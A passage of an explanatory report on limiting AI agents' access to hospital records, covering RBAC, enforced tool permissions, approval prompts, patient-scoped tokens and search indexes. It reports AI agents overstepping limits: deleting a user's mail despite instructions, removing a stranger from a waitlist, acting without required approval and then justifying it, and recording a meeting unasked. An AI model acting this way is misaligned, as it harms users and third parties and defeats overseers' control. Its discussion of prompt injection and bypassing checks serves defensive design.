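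The Otter incident in Ontario shows what can happen when someone's access continues after the reason for it has ended. The fullest account is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*, a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to the hospital, dated October 27, 2025.

A physician who left a hospital in June 2023 had used his personal email address for the invitation to its virtual hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. This was against hospital policy. The organizer didn't remove him from the invitation when he left, so the meetings stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024, he installed Otter, an AI transcription tool, on his own device. Otter found the meeting link in his calendar, and on September 23 it joined and recorded the discussion without notice. Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription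 tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician himself had not attended the rounds since he left.

The hospital found out because Otter emailed the people on the invitation a summary and a link to the transcript. The transcript covered seven inpatients and included names, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment. The hospital canceled the tool's invitation and told the 65 recipients to delete the email. Fifty-three confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The former physician confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his own accounts and devices. The hospital also told him to ask Otter to delete the recorded information, but he didn't respond to that request.

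On December 17, nearly three months after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach and wrote to five of the patients. The other two had died. It sent one notice to an estate trustee and placed the other in the patient's EHR because it knew of no trustee.

The hospital then used its firewall to block Otter and similar tools on site, and added AI to its privacy training. The physician had taken that training in 2021 and 2022, before it covered AI tools. The firewall probably would not have prevented this breach, because the physician no longer worked there and the tool was on his own device. The commissioner's office made recommendations that fit the case better. It told the hospital to ask Otter directly to delete the data, and to require hosts of virtual meetings about patients to admit each participant by hand. It also recommended an audit of how the hospital ends access when staff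 leave, including access to calendar invitations.

### Ending credentials

The meeting link was in effect a credential. It admitted anyone who had it and had no expiry date, and nobody had listed it as something to cancel when the physician left. He probably had little use for it, but it became dangerous once software could act on it without his attention. Access that a person has forgotten may do no harm for years, but an agent that searches a calendar or password store may use whatever it finds.

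For the discharge-summary agent, short-lived tokens deal with much of this automatically. A ten-minute token from a doctor's last shift will have expired by the next day. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, proposes something similar in Bettelheim's article.

Token expiry is not enough if the agent can keep getting new tokens. Some systems renew an agent's tokens indefinitely after a user approves it once, so the hospital has to cancel that standing approval when the doctor leaves or moves to another ward. It also has to revoke the agent's own key when it retires the agent or changes suppliers. The hospital can test this by disabling a dummy doctor's account and checking that every agent acting for her stops, including any that another agent has called.

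### Agents that patients send

Patients are starting to use their own agents for tasks such as booking appointments. In *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, thinks health systems will have to either block these agents or build their own. Blocking may be hard to enforce, because an agent that signs in with the patient's password can look like the patient.

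Many hospitals already have a better model in proxy access, which lets a parent or carer use a patient's online account under their own login. A hospital could also give an agent its own login, so that the log shows both the patient and the agent, and the patient can cancel the agent's access without changing her password. But the hospital doesn't control the agent or know how well its maker has secured it. NIST's project leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. In *When AI agents interact*, the Australian government's National AI Centre advises organizations that connect to strangers' agents to assume that they might face attack or manipulation.

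A patient's agent should be able to open only that patient's record, which limits the privacy risk to other patients. The agent can still harm them by competing for something scarce. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. A patient's agent could similarly remove another patient from the waiting list for a scan.

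## Defining the agent's role and tools

Once the EHR can identify the discharge-summary agent, the hospital has to decide what the agent may do. It bases staff members' access mostly on their jobs, so a new ward nurse gets the same access as the other ward nurses. The formal version of this approach is role-based access control (RBAC). Much of it works for agents too, but a hospital role covers a whole occupation, which is broader than the agent's single task.

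### Role-based access control

Ferraiolo and Kuhn, then working at NIST, proposed role-based access control (RBAC) in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). US security standards of the time recognized two kinds of access control. Military systems labeled information by secrecy and checked each reader's clearance. Elsewhere, users decided who else could open the files they controlled. Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that this second approach was wrong for many organizations because their staff don't own the information they use. For example, a doctor may prescribe drugs but must not be able to pass that right to a nurse. In RBAC, an administrator assigns permissions to roles and roles to people, following the organization's rules.

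The model has three rules:

1. A user can carry out an action only if she has an active role.
2. The administrator must have authorized her to use that role.
3. The role must include the action.

These are necessary conditions, so a hospital can add others. A nurse with the right role may still need a treatment relationship with the patient.

Ravi Sandhu and colleagues published a fuller version in 1996, and a US national standard followed in 2004. This version has a set of users U, a set of roles R, a set of permissions P and a set of sessions. Two relations connect them:

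- **User assignment**, UA ⊆ U × R, lists which users hold which roles.
- **Permission assignment**, PA ⊆ P × R, lists which permissions belong to which roles.

A session is one login by one user, who can activate some or all of her roles. If R(s) is the set of roles active in session s, her permissions in that session are {p ∈ P : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ R(s)}. A nurse who also helps with billing can log in with only her billing role, so she can't open clinical notes by accident.

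Roles save administrators a lot of work. If 500 nurses each need 40 permissions, a hospital without roles maintains 20,000 separate grants. With a nurse role, it maintains 500 user assignments and 40 permission assignments. When a nurse leaves, the administrator deletes one user assignment instead of 40 grants.

The table below shows an invented permission assignment for four hospital roles.

| Permission | Ward nurse | Ward doctor | Pharmacist | Billing clerk |
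|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read clinical notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record that a patient took a dose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prescribe a drug | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dispense a drug | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sign a discharge summary | No | Yes | No | No |
| Send a claim to an insurer | No | No | No | Yes |

Roles can also contain other roles. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's hospital example, the doctor role includes everything in the intern role, which includes everything in a basic "healer" role. If the administrator adds a permission to the healer role, interns and doctors get it too.

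The table assigns prescribing and dispensing to different roles so that a second person sees each prescription before the patient gets the drug. This is separation of duties, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive process alone. A static rule forbids anyone to hold both roles. A dynamic rule lets someone hold both but stops her from dispensing a drug she prescribed. The dynamic rule is more flexible, which may matter in a small hospital at night, but the EHR has to check who wrote the prescription as well as the user's role.

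### How hospital roles go wrong

Narrowly defined roles multiply quickly, a problem security specialists call role explosion. A hospital that distinguishes 40 occupations, 30 wards and three levels of seniority could need 3,600 roles. Someone has to keep every definition current and move staff between roles when they change wards. Administrators who fall behind tend to add new roles without removing old ones, because taking away access that someone still needs causes immediate complaints.

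A few broad roles are easy to set up but can give people too much access, as the case of Centro Hospitalar Barreiro Montijo, a Portuguese hospital group, shows. In 2018, Portugal's data protection authority fined it €400,000 under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement* reports that the hospital had 985 registered doctor profiles but only 296 doctors, and that doctors could open every patient's file, whatever their specialty. It relied on press reports because the authority had not published its decision. Techzine's *Portuguese hospital receives GDPR fine for inadequate patient data security* adds that nine social workers had access to clinical data and that a test profile gave unlimited access.

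Garrigues' *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal* breaks down the fine into €300,000 for indiscriminate access and €100,000 for inadequate security measures. The hospital had no internal rules for creating or deleting accounts at different levels of access. It contested the fine. Sharma's *GDPR Case Study* explains that the hospital pointed to its use of an external data processing service, but the authority held the hospital responsible. A hospital that buys an agent from a supplier should expect to be held responsible too.

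In RBAC terms, the permission assignment gave the doctor role too much access, and the user assignment gave the role to too many accounts. The hospital needed to fix both. If it had only deleted the 689 surplus profiles, 296 doctors could still have opened every file. Only limiting doctors to their specialties would have left hundreds of accounts with a doctor's access for no apparent reason.

### Permissions for one task

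Giving the discharge-summary agent its own role is better than assigning it the ward doctor role, which would be quicker but would also let it prescribe drugs and sign its own summaries. Creating one role for each agent could lead to role explosion in a hospital with hundreds of agents. But each role has few permissions and changes only when the hospital changes the agent's task. Agents with similar tasks can also inherit from a shared role, such as one for reading charts.

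The hospital can define the role by choosing which tools the agent may call, which actions it may take with each tool, and which argument values it may use. An argument is a detail the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a date range or a document's status. The next table defines the invented agent's role in this way.

| Tool | Action allowed | Limits on argument values |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Read | This stay, plus up to five older notes per draft |
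| Problem list | Read | Current problems |
| Medication list | Read | Drugs on admission, during the stay and at discharge |
| Lab results | Read | Results from the past 12 months |
| Imaging reports | Read | This stay, plus up to five older reports per draft |
| Discharge summary | Draft | Status must be "unsigned", with up to three versions per request |
| Orders | None | |
| Messages to patients | None | |

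Each call also has to name a patient the agent may work on, and which patients those are depends on who is on the ward. The other limits are guesses, and the hospital should adjust them after a trial. The cap of five older notes is a compromise. Ideally, the agent would open an older note only if a current one refers to it, but software can't easily check that, so the rule limits the number of notes, which is easy to count.

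The design of the tools matters as much as the table. Ferraiolo and Kuhn point out that a bank teller and an accounting supervisor may need to read and write the same files, one to record deposits and the other to correct mistakes, but each may run only certain procedures. The hospital can likewise give the agent a tool that only saves an unsigned discharge draft. A general tool for writing to the record would need many more rules about its arguments, and each rule could contain a mistake.

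Some limits apply to more than one call. The policy language in *AgentCap* (2026) lets an administrator set an expiry time and a budget for a permission, and forbid combinations of actions. For example, reading a patient's notes and emailing an outside address may each be acceptable, but an agent that does both could leak the notes. An administrator who forbids the combination is applying separation of duties to a single program.

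### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to enforce these limits is to write them into the agent's prompt. This is worth doing because an agent that knows its limits will waste less time on calls that will fail. But the model may not comply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

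The agent may also lose the instruction, because the software around the model often replaces earlier text with a summary when a session gets long. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which these summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. An agent that drafts one patient summary at a time may never run long enough for this to happen, but one that works through a whole ward in a single session could.

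People who write rules in a prompt may not realize that nothing enforces them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules in those files had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can block a particular command, but it has no built-in control for a rule against putting customer secrets in logs, because something has to judge what counts as a secret. A team can write its own checks where no built-in control exists. The study did not test whether the agent broke the rules.

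Software can enforce some of a hospital's rules for an agent, but others depend on the model's judgment. The hospital can easily enforce "Don't place orders" by withholding the ordering tool, but the model must decide how to apply "leave out details that the next doctor doesn't need." Marking which rules software enforces would at least show the hospital where it still depends on the model.

### A second model as checker

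A second model can read each request and decide whether it complies with the rules. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this approach in a hospital setting, using GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 3, which are now old models. The test had 316 examples built from questions about intensive care patients, each asked by a physician, a nurse or an administrator. Each role could use only some of the databases, so the system had to refuse any question that required a database closed to that role.

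With the rules in the agent's own prompt, 66% to 88% of decisions were correct, depending on the model. A separate model that checked the agent's work got 92% to 98% right. Xiang and colleagues' system, in which the second model turns the rules into code and runs it, reached 98% to 99%. The long list of rules in its prompt also made the agent worse at its job. With GPT-4, it correctly answered 3.2% of the permitted questions, down from 100% without the rules.

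In one case, the checker wrongly let through a nurse's question that required both medication and diagnosis data. Nurses had no access to diagnoses in this test, but the checker added them to the nurse's list of permitted databases. Current models would probably make fewer such errors. However, the test didn't include anyone trying to fool the checker, and a model that reads the same chart as the agent could be misled by the same planted text.

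The test also used models for a job that doesn't need one. Each role had a fixed list of permitted databases, and ordinary code can compare a request with a list without error. GuardAgent gets some of this benefit by running code, but a model writes new code for each check. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a review of 21 proposed permission systems, doesn't classify such enforcement as deterministic, because the model that writes the code can make mistakes or fall for prompt injection.

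### Code outside the model

Code that runs between the agent and the EHR can apply the permission table to every call.

AC4A, the system that Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe, shows how such a check can work. Each permission pairs an action, such as reading, with a set of resources. The resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read a calendar for 2026 includes every month of that year. When the agent makes a call, the application works out which resources the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the resources that the agent has permission to use, and allows the call only if nothing remains:

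needed resources − permitted resources = ∅

Suppose the agent asks to read a patient's notes from May 1 to May 5 but has permission to read only those from May 1 to May 3. AC4A subtracts the permitted notes from the requested ones, and the call fails because the notes for May 4 and 5 remain. It does this separately for each action, so permission to write notes for those two days would not let the agent read them.

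AC4A relies on the application to report correctly what each call needs. In a hospital, this would probably be the EHR supplier's job. If a call for "this stay" also returned psychiatric notes from an earlier one, AC4A could not detect this. Michael and Roesner don't count AC4A as deterministic, because an outside supplier could use AI in the functions that make these decisions. Information can also leak through permitted resources. An agent that can't see a patient's diagnoses may still infer HIV from the medication list. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, which shows that the design works but gives little evidence of how well it would handle a hospital's data.

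Whether a call is safe may also depend on what the agent did before it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to everyone and users can't loosen them. In its framework, SEAgent, an administrator labels every agent, tool and database. SEAgent tracks how information moves between them and then allows a call, blocks it or asks the user. For example, a hospital could let the agent read a faxed letter and save a draft, but block it from sending any outside message after reading the letter.

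None of the attacks in Ji and colleagues' tests succeeded, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection. The tests cover the main ways hostile text reaches an agent, including through other agents. Ji and colleagues assume the tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when hostile text prompts them to. The results are therefore weaker evidence about agents that overstep through their own errors, though a rule that blocks a call should work whatever the cause.

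### Checking argument values

A hospital should not assume that the software it uses to build an agent includes such checks. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three popular products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the argument values in each call against a policy before running it. They may check the format, but a correctly formatted patient number can still belong to the wrong patient.

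Developers can add the missing check themselves. Mellafe Zuvic built one called ScopeGate, which works through each call in order:

1. It denies the call if the tool isn't in the policy.
2. It denies the call if a restricted argument has a value outside the allowed list.
3. For payments, it denies any amount outside the allowed range.
4. For actions that must not happen twice, it denies a call without a key that identifies repeats.
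5. It allows the call only if every check passes, and treats any error as a denial.

To test ScopeGate, its developer wrote a tool call that redirected a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code carried out the call on a mock payment system, while ScopeGate denied it. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 attacks in a fixed set and all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that adapted to its refusals. These are good results for a simple program, but the developer chose the tests himself, and other attackers might get through.

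Testing found one flaw in an early version. Computers can represent an invalid number as NaN ("not a number"), which is never greater or less than any number. A rule that denies amounts greater than $100 therefore lets NaN through. The same mistake in an agent that prepares orders could let an invalid drug dose past a safety limit. A safe rule allows a dose only if it is a number between zero and the maximum.

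These checks matter more if a hospital uses cheaper models. Mellafe Zuvic summarizes tests of 27 models in which attackers disguised an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the action in an average of 60% of trials, compared with 19% for the leading ones. Some models never attempted it, but a hospital may change models several times a year, and a check outside the model keeps working after each change.

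Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that fixed yes-or-no rules are too crude for agents, which can also summarize or redact. They want a separate reasoning system that considers who is asking and why. If a senior manager and a junior analyst both asked for a financial report, the manager would get the full details and the analyst an overview without client names. This would be useful in a hospital too, where a billing clerk might need the length of a patient's stay but not the reason for it. But their paper is a proposal without test results, and they still want formal logic to make the final decisions. A hospital can combine fixed rules with a model's judgment by letting the model redact or refuse access that the rules allow, without letting it override their refusals.

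### Keeping permissions out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own permissions can remove any limit they set. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model, only an administrator can change permissions, and AC4A doesn't let agents change theirs without the user's consent. The hospital also has to block indirect ways of changing permissions. For instance, an agent that can write files must not be able to write to the file that contains its permissions.

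Experts disagree on whether a model may help write the rules. Mellafe Zuvic says that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even indirectly or in advance. Otherwise, the text that corrupts a request could also corrupt the rule that should block it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a more permissive system called Progent, in which a model drafts and updates the rules and ordinary code enforces them. A mathematical check identifies any change that would expand the agent's access, and those changes require approval. Progent makes sense for a general assistant whose tasks vary from hour to hour. The discharge-summary agent's table has only eight rows, so a person can write it by hand.

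The hospital also has to keep records of approvals away from the agent. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an agent may carry out an approved action several times if it retries, changes its plan or restarts after a crash. Suppose a doctor approves one dose of a drug, and the agent places the order but never receives confirmation. If it tries again, the patient could get two doses. To prevent this, the software that issues approvals has to count how often the agent has used each one and store the count where the agent can't alter it.

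### Human approval

Some actions need a person's approval even if the agent prepares them well. The discharge-summary agent needs approval only when the doctor reads and signs the draft. If the ward's doctors had to approve every tool call, they would face 162 prompts a day. If code enforces the permission table, they review only six drafts, all for summaries they had to produce anyway.

An agent that prepares drug orders would need approval for each order. The doctor should see the patient, drug and dose that the EHR will receive, because the agent's description of the order could be wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the actions went ahead without a prompt because users had enabled automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action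 would do. A prompt that asks a doctor to approve "medication update" is unclear in the same way.

The main objection to approval prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous one. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated reviewer caught 89%. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and paid testers may care less than doctors about the outcome. Even so, a hospital should not count on a doctor to catch a dangerous order after dozens of harmless ones.

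People may also grow less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests they were reading less closely.

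Standing rules could reduce the number of prompts, but they help only if they settle whether an action is allowed. In his study of user-written policies, Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another group chose "allow," "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked excessive actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower.

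This happened because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The result also shows that individual approval can help somewhat, at least for the first 18 prompts. Hospital administrators are in a better position than these participants because they know the agent's task in advance. They can choose "never" for orders and "allow" for reading notes from the current stay, and keep "ask" for the few actions that depend on a doctor's judgment.

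*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes other ways for an agent to ask for approval less often. A user can approve a whole plan instead of each step, or the agent can work freely inside a closed environment and ask only when it needs to go outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls such environments safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Maintenance takes much more work for a coding agent that may need almost any tool than for an agent that uses the same six every day.

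Whichever method a hospital chooses, it should check that the product waits for approval. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When set to "Needs approval," the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without it. It created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, said that it had inferred permission from their request. The product may have changed since then, but a hospital can easily repeat the test in a copy of the EHR with fictional patients. It can ask the agent to do something that needs approval, leave the prompt unanswered and see whether the agent acts anyway.

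## Limiting the agent to current patients

The permission table for the discharge-summary agent lists the kinds of information the agent may read, but not which patients' records it may open. A role can't set that limit. Every ward doctor needs to read clinical notes, so the hospital gives that permission to the ward doctor role, and each ward doctor can open the notes of all 400,000 patients. The agent's narrower role has the same problem, because permission to read the notes from "this stay" works for any patient's stay. The hospital also has to check whether the user has a treatment relationship with the patient.

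### How hospitals link staff to patients

Hospitals usually infer treatment relationships from records they keep for other reasons. An admission links a patient to a ward, an appointment links them to a clinic, and a referral links them to a specialist. Team lists and shift plans then link the ward or clinic to its staff.

*A formal security policy for an NHS electronic health record service* (Becker, 2005) uses an invented patient, Bob, as an example. Bob's family doctor refers him to a heart specialist, and the referral lets the specialist open his record. After the appointment, a receptionist registers Bob with a surgical team and a ward, which gives the surgeons and ward nurses access too. When the hospital ends Bob's registration, its staff's relationships with him end automatically, and nobody has to keep a list of who may see his record or remember to remove people from it.

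Rules like these often compare units rather than people. Let W(s, t) be the set of units where staff member s works at time t, and C(p, t) the set of units caring for patient p at that time. The relationship exists if the two sets overlap:

W(s, t) ∩ C(p, t) ≠ ∅

A nurse on the 30-bed ward can therefore open all 30 records, including those of patients only her colleagues look after. A tighter rule would cause problems whenever one nurse covered for another.

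### Norway's decision-based access

Since 2001, Norway's standard for electronic records has called for access based on decisions about care. Normen's *Access control* (2015), guidance that accompanies the country's code of conduct for information security in health care, explains that a doctor's role determines which decisions about care she may make or help carry out. To open a patient's record, she also needs someone to have recorded a decision that involves her in that patient's care. The EHR can record routine decisions automatically, for instance when a ward admits a patient. Access should end when it is no longer needed.

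*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on how this works in practice, repeats an example from the standard. A surgeon operates on a patient, orders a check-up in a year's time and notes which information the check-up will require. A year later, a different doctor does the check-up. His role in the surgical department lets him do check-ups, and the surgeon's recorded decision lets him open this patient's record. The EHR logs that he opened it for that check-up.

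Most Norwegian hospitals used less precise software from DIPS, the country's largest supplier of hospital EHRs. It had 16 rules that automatically gave staff access to records, in cases such as patients on the ward, patients on the operating list, planned visits and referrals awaiting assessment. For a patient on the ward, the software checked whether the employee had access to that unit. If no rule applied, staff could grant themselves access by choosing a reason from a list.

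Hystad used four rounds of questionnaires to ask 18 staff at a hospital in southern Norway and 17 experts in managing such systems what they found hard. The staff ranked the shortage of automatic rules first, then the shortage of reasons that matched what they were doing. They also said they had to grant themselves access too often, for example to check test results or deal with a patient whose treatment had ended. Some felt that doing so made them look like suspects. The experts complained that the EHR had no link to the personnel system, so they had to update access by hand.

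Hystad chose to survey staff who often needed exceptions, and they agreed only weakly on the ranking, so the survey is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. But the hospital did give staff wider access than it had planned, partly because they found the exceptions cumbersome.

### Confirming relationships from Finnish logs

Finnish law requires the EHR to confirm a treatment relationship before it opens a record. Ristimäki, Pohjanvuori and Pätsi (2015), in *Preliminary validation of treatment relationship confirmed by event log applications*, tested whether software could confirm the relationship afterwards instead. They combined one hospital district's logs, collected on two days in June and September, with referrals, bookings, admissions, and shift plans showing where each employee was working. The software confirmed a relationship if the patient, the employee and the logged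 event belonged to the same unit or group of units.

| Part of the hospital or system | Log entries without a confirmed relationship |
|---|---|
| Non-surgical departments | 1.6% |
| Surgical departments | 1.9% |
| Psychiatry | 2.5% |
| Emergency care | 3.2% |
| Infection reporting system | 5.1% |
| Radiology system | 7.2% |

The unconfirmed entries made up about 2% of the total. Ristimäki and colleagues stress that they were not reporting misuse. They checked each unconfirmed view in the non-surgical departments and found that about a third were by medical support staff, who serve many wards. Another quarter resulted from missing or wrong information about where someone worked. Some employees, such as infection-control nurses, billing staff and archivists, never have a treatment relationship with a patient but still need records to do their jobs.

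The study covers only two days in one district, and a confirmed relationship shows only that the employee and the patient were in the same part of the hospital, not that the employee needed the record. Still, a simple rule accounted for nearly all of the activity. Using the same rule to block staff would be risky. The Michigan health system has 4 million log entries a week, so a rule that refused 2% of them would cause 80,000 refusals a week, most of them probably wrong.

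### England's legitimate relationships

The English National Health Service (NHS) planned to block staff who had no relationship with the patient, but it now lets some staff declare one themselves. In 2007, the government told Parliament that, in general, only members of a team caring for a patient would be able to see the record (Hansard, 2007). The NHS called this link between staff and patient a legitimate relationship. Becker, who studied the plans, found that a 900-page specification required legitimate relationships by December 2010 but didn't explain how to establish them. His own policy, which filled in this and other missing details, needed 375 formal rules.

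The NHS also began to ask patients directly for permission to view their records. *Summary Care Record Implied Consent Model and Permission to View* (Whitfield and Fox, 2009) describes the rules for a short national record of each patient's medications, allergies and bad reactions to drugs. To view it, staff needed a legitimate relationship with the patient and, except in cases such as emergencies, the patient's permission. Patients who grew tired of the question could tell staff not to ask again, but this opened the record to all authorized staff involved in their care, including people they had never met.

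The NHS still uses legitimate relationships, but in a looser form. NHS Digital's *Information governance for Summary Care Records (SCR)* defines one as having a good reason to see a record because of involvement in the patient's care. A receptionist can record the relationship, or a clinician can claim it herself. A self-claimed relationship triggers an alert, and a privacy officer checks attendance records to confirm that the organization was treating the patient. That check would not catch a nurse who looked up her neighbor while he was a patient in her hospital. Other software could once create, change and look up relationships through an interface that NHS Digital's *Legitimate Relationship Service* lists as retired.

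### Patient context in SMART on FHIR

Hospitals can limit an agent much more tightly by giving it access to one patient at a time. SMART on FHIR, the standard by which apps connect to an EHR, already supports this. FHIR is a common format that divides a record into resources, such as an Observation for a lab result or an Encounter for a visit or hospital stay. SMART uses OAuth tokens to control which resources an app can reach. HL7, which publishes both, calls these permissions scopes.

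A scope has three main parts: a level (patient, user or system), a type of resource and a list of actions. The letters c, r, u, d and s stand for create, read, update, delete and search. The examples below come from HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* and *SMART App Launch*, and the first is shortened. The last column applies each level to the invented hospital.

| Scope | What it allows | Patients within reach |
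|---|---|---|
| patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory | Reading and searching one patient's lab results | 1 |
| user/Encounter.rs | Reading and searching the visits and stays that the user may open | 400,000 if the doctor may open every record, 30 if the EHR limits her to the ward |
| system/Encounter.rs | Reading and searching the visits and stays in whatever data the hospital has set aside for the app | Up to 400,000 |

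With a patient-level scope, the EHR also has to specify which patient the app may work on. If a doctor starts the app with a patient's chart open, the EHR can pass that selection to the app in what HL7 calls the launch context. The agent can't switch patients by putting a different patient ID in a tool call, because the token covers only the selected patient. System-level scopes suit programs that run with no user present, so they can't rely on a doctor's selection.

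Products may not enforce every scope level properly. igia's *SMART-on-FHIR Overview* describes a toolkit for health apps in which any user-level scope gives access, by default, to all records of the type it names. Developers have to add limits for individual users themselves. A hospital can test its own EHR by giving a dummy doctor's account access to one fictional patient, then having an app use that account to request a second fictional patient's record.

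Scopes can also grant more access than their names suggest. A scope for one category of observation covers every observation in that category, including those that also belong to other categories. If the EHR files an HIV test under both "laboratory" and a more sensitive category, an app with permission to read laboratory results can read the HIV test.

### Keeping the agent on its ward

A patient-level token doesn't show whether the doctor has any business with that patient. If her own login opens all 400,000 records, she can open her neighbor's chart and start the agent there. The discharge-summary agent therefore needs both a token for one patient and a check against the ward's current list. In the invented hospital, this works as follows:

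1. The doctor opens a patient's chart and asks for a draft.
2. The EHR sends the patient's number to the server that issues tokens.
3. The server checks that the patient is on the ward's list and that the doctor is working on that ward.
4. The server issues a ten-minute token for that patient only.
5. The EHR refuses any tool call that names someone else.
6. The server cancels the token when the agent saves the draft.

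The ward list cuts the number of patients whose records the agent can open from 400,000 to 30, and the token cuts it to one at a time. If a planted instruction hijacked the agent while it was writing a draft, the agent could misuse that patient's record but couldn't open another.

Patients should stay on the list for a while after they leave, because doctors sometimes finish a summary later or correct it when a test result arrives. The Norwegian staff had trouble with this kind of work. If the hospital keeps patients on the list for two days after discharge, and six go home each day, the list grows from 30 to 42, which is still a tiny share of the hospital's records.

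Mistakes in the admissions data will cause some wrong refusals. In a study of Norwegian hospitals cited by Hystad, Røstad recommended an extra reason for self-granted access to cover patients who were on a ward but not correctly registered. Refusing access to a doctor at the bedside could be dangerous. When the agent is refused, the doctor writes the summary herself or asks someone to correct the registration. If 2% of draft requests failed this way (roughly the share of unconfirmed entries in Finland), a ward with six discharges a day would have one failure about every eight days. The hospital can therefore apply a rule to the agent that would be too strict for staff.

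### Search indexes

A check in the EHR controls only requests that reach the EHR. Many AI tools instead search an index, a copy of the notes arranged for fast searching. To build one, software cuts the notes into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts each question the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

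Suppose the hospital's supplier uses system-level access to build one index over all 400,000 patients' notes. While drafting a summary, the agent searches the index for "reaction to penicillin", and the closest match comes from another patient's record. The EHR can't block the search because the search never reaches it. The other patient loses some privacy, and the patient on the ward may go home with a summary that lists someone else's allergy.

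To keep other patients' records out of the results, the search software has to filter passages before retrieving them. It labels every passage with a patient's number, reads the permitted number from the agent's token and searches only the passages that match. The model must not supply the number itself, because a planted instruction could change it.

Some systems search everything first and then discard the passages about other patients. This is less safe because those passages have already passed through the search software and may remain in its temporary files or error logs. It also gives worse answers. If the software retrieves the 20 closest passages and all belong to other patients, the agent gets nothing, even if the right patient's notes mention the allergy.

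An index can also keep notes that the EHR no longer shows. Norwegian patients, for example, have the right to block access to parts of their records. If a patient does this after the software has built the index, the blocked notes stay searchable until someone updates the index. The discharge-summary agent could avoid this problem if the software built a small index of one patient's notes at the start of each draft and deleted it at the end. The notes from a five-day stay may well be short enough for the model to read without an index.

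### Memory between patients

An agent can also reveal what it has already read. Notes it opens stay in the text the model works from until other software clears them. If the agent drafts all six of a day's summaries in one session, the first patient's notes may still be there when it reaches the sixth. The model may then attribute one patient's kidney disease to another. Patient-level tokens don't prevent this, because the agent had a valid token for each patient when it opened the notes.

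*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of access control, because most systems judge each request on its own. Tallam's proposed system, like SEAgent, takes an agent's earlier actions into account. A hospital could use the same idea to refuse any request for a second patient in one session. Tallam's software made each decision in a few millionths of a second, so speed is no obstacle, but the full system still needs to be tested with a working agent.

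Some agents also save notes for later sessions. This long-term memory can improve their performance, as a memory component did for GPT-4.1 on MedAgentBench. But a saved note such as "watch the potassium, as with the man in bed 12" carries one patient's medical details into other patients' care. Memory can also preserve a planted instruction, which could then affect every later draft.

The simplest protection is to start each draft in a new process with no memory of earlier ones, and to delete its working files afterwards. The drafting tool in Groningen already runs each summary in a separate process. If the hospital learns something useful from the agent's mistakes, such as where the EHR stores discharge medications, a person can add it to the standing instructions without including any patient's details.

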